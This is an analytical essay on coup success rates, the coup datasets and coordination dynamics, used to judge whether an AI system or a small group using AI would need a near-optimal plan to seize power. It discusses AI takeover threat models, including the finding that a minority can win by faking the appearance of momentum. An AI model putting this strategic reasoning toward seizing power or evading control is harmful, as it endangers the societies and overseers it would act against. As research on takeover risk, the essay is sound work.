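# What coup success rates and coordination dynamics show about how good a plan to seize power must be

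## What a coup is and why its record bears on takeover plans

A coup d'état, or coup, is a sudden and illegal attempt by people inside a state, most often soldiers, to remove the person who heads it. Between 1950 and 2010, plotters attempted coups in 94 countries and succeeded about half the time. Few other kinds of events provide so many examples of a small group trying to take control of a whole country. The record is therefore of some interest to people outside political science who want to know how hard it would be for an AI system, or a few people commanding AI systems, to take over a society. Much of the answer depends on how good a plan to seize power has to be. Coups are some of the best evidence on that question, though people can draw opposite conclusions from them.

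### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), gives a widely used definition of a coup attempt: an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The target must be the chief executive, so the Nepalese police who rose against their own officers over bad food staged a mutiny. The perpetrators must belong to the state, so the Tanzanian army carried out an invasion when it drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Iran's Mosaddeq in 1953 does count, because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA backed them. Civilians inside the government also qualify. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the military. Powell and Thyne warn that a soldiers-only definition would omit such cases and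 bias the list towards successes. The definition does not require any deaths, and most coups cause none.

A coup needs only a few people who already hold government posts, whereas revolutions and civil wars draw in large parts of the population, who need no tie to the government. The distinction takes some effort to apply. When Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier lists of coups, they removed 153 entries that were really insurgent fighting and 43 that were popular protests. The distinction matters here because a takeover by a small group looks much more like a coup than like a mass rising. *Forum: A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) reprints the strategist Edward Luttwak's 1968 definition, which shows the resemblance. In it, the plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest away from the government.

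Most datasets count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, which is much easier than taking power permanently. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered also requiring the plotters to install a government of their own choosing, but rejected this stricter test because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

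A conspiracy is a plot that the authorities discovered or the plotters abandoned before any overt move. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot before anyone had tried to seize anything. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out, partly because the press often misses them and governments have reason to invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, keeps them as a separate category and lists 281 conspiracies among 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026. It first listed events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. Any success rate therefore depends on whether the list counts plots that end in arrests as failures or leaves them out.

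In a self-coup, or autogolpe, a leader already in office moves quickly and illegitimately against the rest of the government to keep or extend power. This is close to the oldest sense of "coup". According to Powell and colleagues, the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used the word in 1639 for princes' bold acts in defence of their own authority, and it only later came to mean an act against the ruler. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Ordinary coup statistics exclude self-coups, so the success rates that follow cover only attempts to remove a sitting leader.

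### Whether a takeover needs a near-optimal plan

Some people doubt that AI could ever take over because they think the best plan against a whole society would be too hard to compute. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists this among the common reactions to warnings about AI. The doubt draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Nobody knows a method that is sure to find the exact answer for every long list in a reasonable time, and most experts believe none exists.

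The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an early form of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), writing that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. Keith Adams has since restated it in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams argues that hardness results cover every possible method of solution, so hard problems limit any mind, however clever.

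The usual reply is that these results are narrower than they sound. Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that they generally concern finding exact answers to the most general form of a problem, in the worst case. Much more is possible when approximate answers are acceptable. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Branwen also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots trying to defeat humanity would need only better "imperfect heuristics", or rules of thumb, than the ones evolution gave us.

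Walsh anticipates this reply. He grants that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he argues that even a superhuman intelligence could not find a good approximation for some classes of problem. This seems the stronger version of the doubt, but neither Walsh nor Adams shows that seizing power belongs to such a class. Branwen's example also has a weakness, because the opponents of a coup move while it is being planned, unlike the cities on the traveller's route.

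So the dispute is about how good a plan must be. A near-optimal plan is close to the best available, and may be very hard or impossible to compute. An adequate plan is far from the best available but good enough to give a real chance of success. The difficulty of computing the best plan protects a society only if its attackers need a near-optimal one.

Suppose a plan to seize power has five parts, each with the same chance of working independently of the others, and that this chance measures the plan's quality. Suppose also that bad luck or superior force defeats even a flawless plan four times in ten. The plotters' chance of success then depends on whether they need all five parts to work or only one.

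| Chance that each part works | Success if any one part is enough | Success if all five must work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | under 1% |
| 50% | 58% | 2% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 46% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

If any one of the plan's five parts is enough for success, the curve flattens early. A middling plan is adequate, and perfecting it adds two percentage points to the chance of success. If all five parts must work, the same plan is nearly worthless and most of the gain comes from the final improvements, so anything that keeps plotters from reaching the best plan is a serious defence. Takeover stories with a long chain of steps, each of which has to work the first time, fit this second case. We need evidence to tell whether coups do too.

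### Why officers follow the expected winner

One theory of coups gives some reason to expect the early-flattening curve. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of 471 coup attempts with some 300 hours of interviews with participants, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what the others do. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

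In the simplest case, two officers each command a unit, and each must back either the government or the coup. If both back the same side, that side wins and both are safe. If they split, their units fight each other and both may lose everything. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to officer A and the second is its value to officer B. In this example, both officers would rather keep the government.

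| | B backs the government | B backs the coup |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the government** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the coup** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to back the government, A should do the same and get 4 instead of 0. If A expects B to back the coup, A should back it too and get 3 instead of 0. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither officer gains by switching sides alone. In one of them, the coup succeeds although neither officer wanted it. Which one occurs depends on what the officers expect each other to do. With these numbers, A does better by joining the coup if A thinks the chance that B will join is above four in seven, or about 57%.

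The officers Singh interviewed described something similar. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took, and that concern for themselves and their soldiers pushed them towards the likelier winner. An officer who has joined neither side and wants to end up with the winner is a fence-sitter.

Fence-sitters need common knowledge to hold together, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Private opinion is not enough, because even if A and B both favour the government and each knows that the other does, A may worry that B doubts A's nerve and will join the coup for safety. A public statement can create common knowledge because each listener knows that the others are listening too, whereas a hundred private conversations may not. Singh took much of this from Michael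 Chwe's work on common knowledge, as noted on Good Authority, a political science site.

The same logic explains how a minority can win. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research group Forethought, gives an example in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. If two thirds of an army back the incumbent and this is common knowledge among them, the remaining third cannot win. But if each loyal officer is unsure whom the others support, a tenth of the army may be enough, provided everyone else appears to have already joined the coup.

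This favours the view that an adequate plan is enough, since plotters who only need to change people's expectations don't have to defeat an army. But it doesn't settle the question, because in a game with two stable outcomes, small changes near the tipping point can decide which one occurs. If undecided people stay with the government when they put the coup's chance of success at 56% but join the plotters at 58%, a small mistake at the wrong moment could make the coup fail.

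### Position, plan, signal and chance

A coup can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of its plan, so it helps to sort findings about outcomes into position, plan, signal and chance. Position covers the plotters' rank, their posts and the troops who answer to them. Plan is how well they prepared. Signal is what they made others believe about who was winning. It includes what Singh calls "making a fact", which means making success seem so certain that others act in ways that make it certain.

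A coup's success bears directly on how much computing or cleverness a seizure of power requires only when it is due to the plan rather than the plotters' position. If a general wins because other generals listen to him, his success doesn't show that ordinary planning is enough for someone without his position. Plotters rarely lack such a position. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders.

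The headings overlap, and some of the later disagreements are about the overlap. Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, a result that the reviewer for Australian Outlook singles out. Generals may succeed more often because they command more force, which belongs under position. It may also be because people believe a general who announces that the army is with him, which belongs under signal, though the signal works because of his rank. Dia's failure in Senegal is also hard to classify. He held the second-highest office in the state but could not win over the soldiers, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether he lacked the right position, prepared badly or failed to convince people.

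### Two readings of the same record

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. One way to read this is that ordinary plans are good enough. The plotters were officers and politicians of ordinary ability. Because they worked in secret, they could not rehearse properly or sound out most of the people they depended on, and they could not search through the possible plans for the best one. They still succeeded about half the time, against governments that had every reason to guard against them. On this reading, a takeover does not seem to require a near-optimal plan, so the difficulty of computing the best plan should not reassure us.

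The opposite reading is that ordinary coup plans are poor and that the plotters' strong position sometimes makes up for this. The plotters were armed insiders who knew the buildings and routines, often commanded troops in the capital, and could choose their day or drop the idea if it looked hopeless. They still failed half the time, even though failure can mean prison or death and they only had to hold power for a week to be counted as successful. On this view, an outsider with the same plan would do much worse.

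The two readings differ partly on what an even chance of success is worth. Those odds are alarming to a government, bad for a plotter with a comfortable career and a family, and possibly good for one who expects arrest next week. The readings also differ on the facts. If ordinary plans are good enough, careless coups should succeed about as often as careful ones when the plotters hold similar posts, and most failures should look like bad luck. If ordinary plans are poor, careful coups should succeed more often, and histories of failed coups should be full of mistakes that better preparation would have caught. A third possibility, which fits neither reading well, is that outcomes depend so heavily on the plotters' positions that the quality of the plan hardly matters.

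## How often coup attempts succeed and how long the winners last

The claim that about half of coup attempts succeed rests on lists that political scientists have compiled from newspapers, histories and one another's work. A successful coup is easy to identify because the country has a new ruler afterwards, but a failed one may leave only a report of gunfire near a barracks, and researchers have to decide whether it was a coup attempt, a mutiny or a rumour. Many disagreements between lists are therefore about failures, so two researchers who mostly agree on which coups succeeded can still arrive at different success rates.

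### How researchers build the lists

Powell and Thyne merged 14 source lists and got 2,141 possible coup events between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a month or a day, and they combined 882 of them with more complete entries. They checked the remaining 1,259 against news archives, mostly that of the New York Times, and accepted 450 and rejected 809. They then searched the major news media up to 2010 and added seven cases, for a total of 457.

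The largest group of rejected entries, 171, were events for which no evidence could be found. Another 167 involved no overt move against the ruler, and 139 had dates too vague to match to a particular event. Some rejected events were dramatic. In December 1964, for example, the South Vietnamese military dissolved the provisional legislature but left the president in office.

Powell and Thyne's method probably misses some failed coups. According to their codebook, three of the 14 source lists recorded only successful coups, so a failed coup had fewer chances of reaching the merged list. They also worried that the Western press had overlooked events in some regions and periods. They tested whether the entries they could not verify clustered in particular places or years, and found no statistically significant pattern. But this test covers only events that some earlier scholar had listed, so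 it can't detect a failed coup that everyone missed.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, built their Coup Agency and Mechanisms data from Powell and Thyne's list, dropping 34 of its coups and adding 37 others. They left out coups led by civilians and a few events whose plotters they could not identify. To count a coup as successful, they required the plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven, since foreign governments' reactions can still decide the outcome after the first week. The two lists have almost the same total for 1950 to 2017 (477 attempts against 475), even though they differ on some 70 events.

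Several newer datasets also record who carried out each coup. Singh sorted his 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 by whether the leaders came from the top, middle or bottom of the military. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which covers coups since the Second World War and records the coup-makers' identity, goals and relationship to the ruling regime. These details matter most for explaining who wins, and Albrecht and colleagues found that rank makes a large difference.

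The Cline Center's registry has grown by adding events from other lists. Its first version, in 2013, combined five sources, and Cline Center researchers later added Powell and Thyne's events. In 2025 they reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them, and in February 2026 they added 47 from Colpus. They require at least two sources for each entry.

This borrowing makes agreement between the lists weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the five sources behind the Cline Center's first version were also among Powell and Thyne's 14. If the press ignored a failed coup in 1962, most of these lists probably omit it.

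The table lists the main counts. Albrecht and colleagues report the counts by Singh, by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, and by Monty and Donna Marshall, who keep a list at the Center for Systemic Peace. The later count from Powell and Thyne's data comes from *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex.

| List | Years | Events counted | Successes | Success rate |
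|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 2011 paper | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Same data, as counted by Zhu | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
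| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

### Which definitions move the rate

The success rate depends most on whether conspiracies are counted. The Cline Center lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of about 54%, which falls to about 41% if its conspiracies count as failures. The higher figure better reflects how plotters fare once they act openly. Neither figure reliably measures how often a plot ends in power. The lower one might be preferable for that purpose, but it omits undiscovered plots that the conspirators abandoned, and it may include some that a government invented.

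The Cline Center also defines coups broadly. The Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv reproduces the coding rules for the Center's data up to 2019 in *List of coups and coup attempts*. They count a coup as realized if it removes the leader or ends the leader's ability to govern, even if the plotters never take over. The rules set no minimum time in power. They also include seizures of power by rebels, popular revolts, forced resignations and self-coups, which most other lists exclude. Researchers usually notice a popular revolt or a forced resignation because the leader has gone, so these categories probably add more successes than failures. That may be why the Center's success rate for overt attempts is a few points above the others.

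Venezuela in April 2002 shows how much the coding rules affect whether a coup counts as a success. Officers removed President Hugo Chávez, and his supporters restored him within about two days. The Cline Center's data list two realized coups for those days, one against Chávez and a counter-coup against the man who had replaced him. Under the seven-day rule, the coup against Chávez counts as a failure.

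The Center for Systemic Peace counts a coup as successful only if the new leaders exercise effective authority for a month, which is a stricter test than Powell and Thyne's. For 1950 to 2017, it lists 25 fewer successes and 55 more attempts than Powell and Thyne, so its success rate is 40% rather than 49%. Either difference alone would lower the rate to about 44%. The longer test probably explains some of the difference in successes, but the two lists also include different events.

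The measured success rate tends to fall as researchers add events they had missed. In early 2024 the Cline Center listed 443 realized coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies, so 56% of overt attempts had succeeded. Over the next two years it added a net 29 realized coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies, so only about a third of the added overt attempts were successes. Most of the additions were older events taken from other researchers' files, which suggests that the Center's earlier versions had missed more failures than successes. Powell and Thyne did not necessarily overlook the same failures, because they had seen many of these events and rejected them under stricter rules. Still, their estimate that half of attempts succeed is more likely to be too high than too low.

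### Differences between regions and countries

The success rate varies little between regions. The table gives the counts from Powell and Thyne for 1950 to 2010 and from Albrecht and colleagues for 1950 to 2017. The two sets of regions differ slightly because Albrecht and colleagues group North Africa with the Middle East.

| Region | Attempts, Powell and Thyne | Success rate | Attempts, Albrecht and colleagues | Success rate |
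|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51% | 181 | 46% |
| Americas | 145 | 48% | 142 | 50% |
| Middle East | 72 | 46% | 77 | 47% |
| Asia | 59 | 56% | 62 | 56% |
| Europe | 12 | 33% | 15 | 27% |

Europe's success rate is an outlier, but one more success there would have raised Powell and Thyne's figure from 33% to 42%. The other regions differ greatly in history, wealth and kind of army, yet their rates are within about ten points of each other on either list.

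Countries appear to differ much more. These are the countries with the most attempts in Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, which Zhu also tabulates.

| Country | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Argentina | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Sudan | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Haiti | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Venezuela | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Iraq | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Syria | 12 | 8 | 67% |
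| Thailand | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Ecuador | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Burundi | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Guatemala | 10 | 5 | 50% |

These samples are too small to show that Syrian governments were easy to overthrow and Iraqi ones hard. A fair coin tossed 12 times lands heads at least eight times in about 19% of trials, so Syria's eight successes in 12 attempts may need no special explanation. Venezuela's 13 failures in 13 attempts do need one, because a fair coin lands tails 13 times in a row only about once in 8,000 trials. The seven-day rule accounts for only one of those failures, in 2002. Without Venezuela, success rates in the remaining ten countries vary no more than the results of ten fair coins usually would.

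A coup's outcome can depend heavily on things that a count leaves out, such as who led it and how well they prepared, even if it looks like a coin toss to someone who knows only the country. The figures therefore don't show that luck decides coups. Samples of this size could also hide real differences of ten or twenty percentage points between countries. Still, a country's record is weak evidence of how good its plotters were, so we can't easily conclude from Thailand's eight successes and Iraq's four that Thai officers planned better.

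### Fewer attempts at similar odds

Coups have become much rarer. Powell and Thyne found that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five a year in the early 2010s.

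Powell and Thyne's stricter list shows an even lower recent level. The figures below come from subtracting the totals of its successive editions, which assumes that later editions left the earlier events largely unchanged.

| Years | Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 439 | 8.3 | 215 | 49% |
| 2003–2010 | 18 | 2.3 | 12 | 67% |
| 2011–2017 | 18 | 2.6 | 8 | 44% |
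| 2018–2023 | 16 | 2.7 | 10 | 63% |

The success rate has no comparable trend. In Powell and Thyne's data it peaked around 1970 and 1980, declined until about 2000 and rose again from 2003. They took the 12 successes in 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 as a sign that coups were still a serious danger. The rate was lower from 2011 to 2017 and higher again from 2018 to 2023. From 2003 to 2023 as a whole, plotters succeeded in 30 of 52 attempts, or 58%. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least 30 successes, so the apparent rise may be chance.

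The success rate stayed roughly the same while the number of attempts fell by about two thirds. This could happen even if governments became harder to overthrow, because plotters choose when to act. If they give up on hopeless plans, a stronger government may face fewer attempts without defeating a larger share of them.

News coverage can give a different impression because successful coups get more attention. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists the countries where soldiers have seized power since 2020: Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon. The list leaves out attempts that failed in the same years, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government for several hours in the capital, and allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) treats the fighting as an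 unsuccessful attempt to seize power.

The older numbers are not final either. On the day of the Niger attempt, Powell and Thyne posted a notice that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise their data. Reclassifying a few events would hardly change the success rate across all of the roughly 490 attempts, but it could easily change the rate for recent years. If two of the ten successes between 2018 and 2023 had been counted as failures, the rate for that period would have been 50% instead of 63%.

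### What happens after the first week

Plotters can hold power for a week before they have won over the provinces, found money to pay the army or learned whether foreign governments will accept them. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations handbook for US officials, therefore classes some coups as contested or reversed rather than simply as successes or failures. It classes Myanmar's 2021 coup as contested, although the generals easily passed the seven-day test. It classes Haiti's 1991 coup, whose leaders held power for about three years before a US-led intervention restored the president, as reversed.

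The seven-day rule also counts brief and lasting victories as equal successes, and a one-month rule would too. Egypt's 1952 coup led to the end of the monarchy. In 1954 Gamal Abdel Nasser, by then a member of the junta, pushed aside General Naguib, who had taken part in the earlier coup. Albrecht and colleagues count both events as coups. Naguib had been at the top for about two years, whereas Nasser ruled until his death in 1970.

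Rulers installed by coups tend to have a weak hold on power. Zhu compared them with the leaders of autocoups, his term for self-coups that keep a leader in office past the legal term. Using survival analysis, which here estimates how the risk of losing office changes over time, he found that rulers installed by coups had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal.

The comparison partly reflects the leaders' starting positions. Someone who has reached the end of a legal term has already had years to appoint allies and get rid of rivals, while a coup leader may have to do both in a hurry. Zhu's count of autocoups also supports this explanation. Of 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, 87 succeeded, or 79%, which is far above the rate for ordinary coups. Incumbents have the advantage of already commanding the state, and there is no reason to think they are much better at planning.

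Bolivia shows how briefly the winners of a coup can hold power. All 23 of its coup attempts came between 1950 and 1984, and 11 succeeded. The ten intervals between those successes fit within 35 years, so they averaged at most three and a half years. The rulers installed by the first ten successful coups therefore lasted no longer than that on average, and some may have left office well before the next coup. But Bolivia is an extreme case, so its figures are weak evidence of how long coup-makers usually rule.

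It is not unusual for one coup leader to overthrow another. Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, and the second removed the officer who had led the first eight months earlier. Powell and Thyne recorded 227 successful coups from 1950 to 2010, but only 94 countries had even one attempt. At most 94 of the successes can have been a country's first in that period, so at least 133 of them, or 59%, happened in countries where a coup had already succeeded since 1950. We cannot tell from this how many of the ousted rulers had themselves taken power by force, because some countries may have held elections in between.

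Some winners last for decades. Syria had several coups before Hafez al-Assad seized power in 1970, and he then ruled until he died in 2000. So an ordinary group of plotters can sometimes turn a sudden seizure of power into lasting control. But the usual success rate doesn't measure how often this happens, and officers who joined a leader on the first day because they expected him to win can desert him later when they expect him to lose. Whether an adequate plan is enough therefore depends on what it is meant to achieve. There is much better evidence that such a plan can often keep plotters in office for a week than that it can give them secure control of a country.

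### The coup trap

Countries that have had a coup are more likely to have another, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. The idea dates to at least 1990, when John Londregan and Keith Poole used the phrase in the title of an article that Powell and Thyne count among the first studies to use worldwide data. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, most scholars agree that a history of coups raises the chance of a future one more than any other structural factor. The Institute for Advanced Study reports that Singh found a previous successful coup to be one of just three factors that explained the likelihood of coups from 1950 to 2000.

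Zhu compares the 491 coup attempts since 1950 with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. An even spread would have given each country about three attempts, but Bolivia had two every three years between 1950 and 1984, Sudan had 17 between 1955 and 2023, and South Africa has had none since 1950. The 11 countries in the table above account for 154 attempts, almost a third of the world total.

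One coup may help cause the next in several ways. A successful coup can teach soldiers and civilians that this is a workable way to change a government. Rulers who fear a coup may also protect themselves in ways that provoke one. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the examples of sidelining powerful officers, setting up rival security forces and relying on an ever smaller circle of loyalists.

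But coups could also cluster without causing each other. Poverty and weak institutions can persist for decades and may make every coup in a country more likely, including the first. The Institute for Advanced Study's essay offers some support for this. Of the 29 coups and attempts it counts after 2010, 22 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Thailand is an exception, with about twenty coups since 1932 despite decades of rapid growth. Singh found that an earlier successful coup predicted later attempts, which fits the idea that soldiers learn from coups that work. But a weak state could also produce both an early success and many later attempts, so his result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

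People in countries caught in the coup trap attempt coups more often, but they do not seem to get better at them. In the 11 countries with the most attempts, plotters succeeded 68 times out of 154, or 44%. Elsewhere they succeeded 177 times out of 337, or 53%. Without Venezuela, the rate in the coup-prone countries rises to 48%, close to the rate elsewhere. Officers in Bolivia or Sudan had many earlier coups to learn from, and some had probably taken part in one. If experience greatly improved their plans and better plans greatly improved their chances, we might expect them to succeed more often than plotters in countries where coups were rare. They didn't, which is some evidence that better planning does not help much. This evidence is weak because the governments of those countries had just as many coups to learn from.

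## Why a success rate near one half reveals little about planning

Coup success rates differ surprisingly little between countries and decades, though we would expect them to differ a lot if outcomes depended mainly on how strong the government was. One explanation is that plotters wait until their chances look good enough and drop the idea if that never happens. A list of attempts then contains only the plots that seemed worth launching to the people behind them. This selection effect makes the success rate a poor guide to how good the plans were.

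### When plotters choose to act

Suppose plotters gain V if they win, lose L if they fail, and neither gain nor lose anything if they wait. If their chance of success is p, acting is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(V + L). That fraction is their launch threshold, the chance of success above which they prefer acting to waiting.

If they would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success (L = V), the threshold is one half. If they would lose three times as much as they would gain (L = 3V), it is 3V/4V, or three quarters.

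Zhu applies this calculation to coups, taking it from earlier work that includes Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt's *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016). But nobody can measure V or L. In Ghana in 1979, Jerry Rawlings narrowly avoided execution after a failed attempt. Three weeks later he overthrew General Fred Akuffo, and Akuffo and many senior members of his government were executed. Because stakes like these are hard to quantify, Zhu treats the gain and the loss as roughly equal. That gives a threshold of 50%, very close to the 49.9% of attempts that succeeded.

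The match between the 50% threshold and the observed success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu assumed that V and L were equal instead of estimating them. The threshold is also a minimum, so plotters who act only when their chances exceed 50% should succeed more than half the time on average. Their success rate should be close to 50% only if most of them act as soon as they reach the threshold.

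Plotters might well wait to act until their chance of success reaches about 50%. Imagine a group that starts with a 20% chance and slowly wins over more officers. Every extra month brings a risk of discovery, so it acts once its chance reaches 50%. A second group, led by the commander of the capital's garrison, starts at 45% and needs only a little preparation to reach 50%. Both groups act with the same chance, but the first owes most of it to planning and the second to its leader's position. If the government doubles its guards, both groups will need longer to prepare and one may give up, but any group that acts will still have a chance of about 50%.

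### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 groups in each of two worlds are considering a coup, and that each group acts if its chance of success is at least 40%. Planning matters greatly in the first world, where careless groups have a 10% chance of success and careful groups have a 50% chance. In the second world, planning hardly matters, and success depends on whether the plotters hold strong positions, as 100 of the groups do.

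| | Planning matters greatly | Planning hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with a careless plan | 10% | 49% in a strong position, 9% otherwise |
| Chance with a careful plan | 50% | 51% in a strong position, 11% otherwise |
| Groups that plan carefully | 100 | 200, including 50 in strong positions |
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts if every group planned carefully | 400 | 100 |
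| Successes if every group planned carefully | 200 | 51 |

A historian with a perfect list of attempts would find 100 attempts and 50 successes in either world. The last two rows show what would happen if all 400 groups learned to plan carefully. In the first world, attempts and successes would both quadruple, so the success rate would stay at 50%. In the second world, where planning hardly matters, the rate would change more, rising to 51%.

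This weakens one argument about the coup trap, namely that experience can't help plotters much because plotters in coup-prone countries don't succeed more often. If experience had made Bolivian officers better planners, they might have attempted more coups without succeeding in a larger share of them.

It also makes careful attempts harder to compare with careless ones. Plotters in weak positions have to prepare well before a coup is worth trying, whereas well-placed plotters can reach the threshold with a sloppy plan. Among attempted coups, careful plans may therefore be more common where the plotters were weakly placed, and careful and careless coups may succeed equally often even if planning helps a great deal. A fair comparison has to involve plotters with similar posts, and even then the careless ones who acted probably had some other advantage.

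The successes still show that people can sometimes seize a state with an ordinary plan when conditions suit them, because it is very unlikely that all or even most of those plotters had a plan close to the best available. But the 50% rate doesn't measure how often conditions suit them. There was only about one successful coup for every 50 country-years.

### Capozza's explanation of the steady rate

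*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) takes the selection argument further than Zhu does. Capozza argues that attempted coups are not a random sample of possible coups, because a core of plotters moves at the first moment when its prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not anything about the governments they attack. In Capozza's view, this is why the rate is near one half and has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer.

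The launch threshold implies that the success rate should change only if the reward for success (V) or the penalty for failure (L) changes, however strong governments become. This gives a testable prediction that coup attempts should be rarer and succeed more often where failed plotters face execution than where they face exile. Without separate evidence about punishments and rewards, the argument risks being circular, because we would infer from the 50% rate that risk and reward are about equal, and then use that equality to explain the rate.

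Capozza also holds that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. The threshold could explain this if such people have more to lose from a failed coup and so wait for better odds. But Capozza's claim is hard to reconcile with Powell and Thyne's warning that leaving civilians out of a list of coup attempts would bias it towards successes, which implies that civilians, who usually have no troops, succeed less often than soldiers.

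The theory behind these claims treats a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite. Each member contributes "pivotal weight", which comes from arms, command and proximity. Extra people add nothing by themselves, so a mob does not become a coup by growing larger. Of position, plan, signal and chance, pivotal weight belongs almost entirely to position. If Capozza is right, a clever outsider with no weapons, no authority over soldiers and no access to the centre of government would gain little from having many followers.

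Elites join coups because the winners purge the losers, and a fence-sitter who waits too long may end up among the losers. Capozza concludes that fence-sitters act early for their own safety, whereas in many kinds of collective action people prefer to let others take the risks. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a faction, but only up to a point, because purging also hurts those who do it and people will not join a junta that they fear too much. In the extreme case, terror makes the state worthless to whoever would win it, so the risk of a coup disappears. Capozza also finds that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them, presumably because a threat to everyone gives everyone a reason to act.

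Independent research supports the premise that winners purge. Goldring and Matthews (2024) note in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that earlier research found dictators purging military elites after coups, and they argue that whom dictators purge depends on what they stand to gain and lose. But Zhu points out that coup leaders may break their promises and purge people who could threaten them later, so a potential ally may be safer siding with the incumbent. Whether fear of a purge helps the plotters or the government probably depends on which of them people expect to win.

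### Models of the attempt and the outcome together

If selection matters, the number of attempts should vary much more than the success rate, and it does across types of government. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) gives the figures below for 1950 to 2023. In a personalist regime one leader dominates the army and the government, and in a dominant-party regime a ruling party does. The attempt rates are Zhu's counts of coups divided by the number of country-years.

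| Type of government | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant-party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

Military governments faced coup attempts more than seven times as often as democracies, but the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if plotters everywhere waited for similar odds, but also if the odds were similar everywhere for some other reason and people in military regimes wanted power more.

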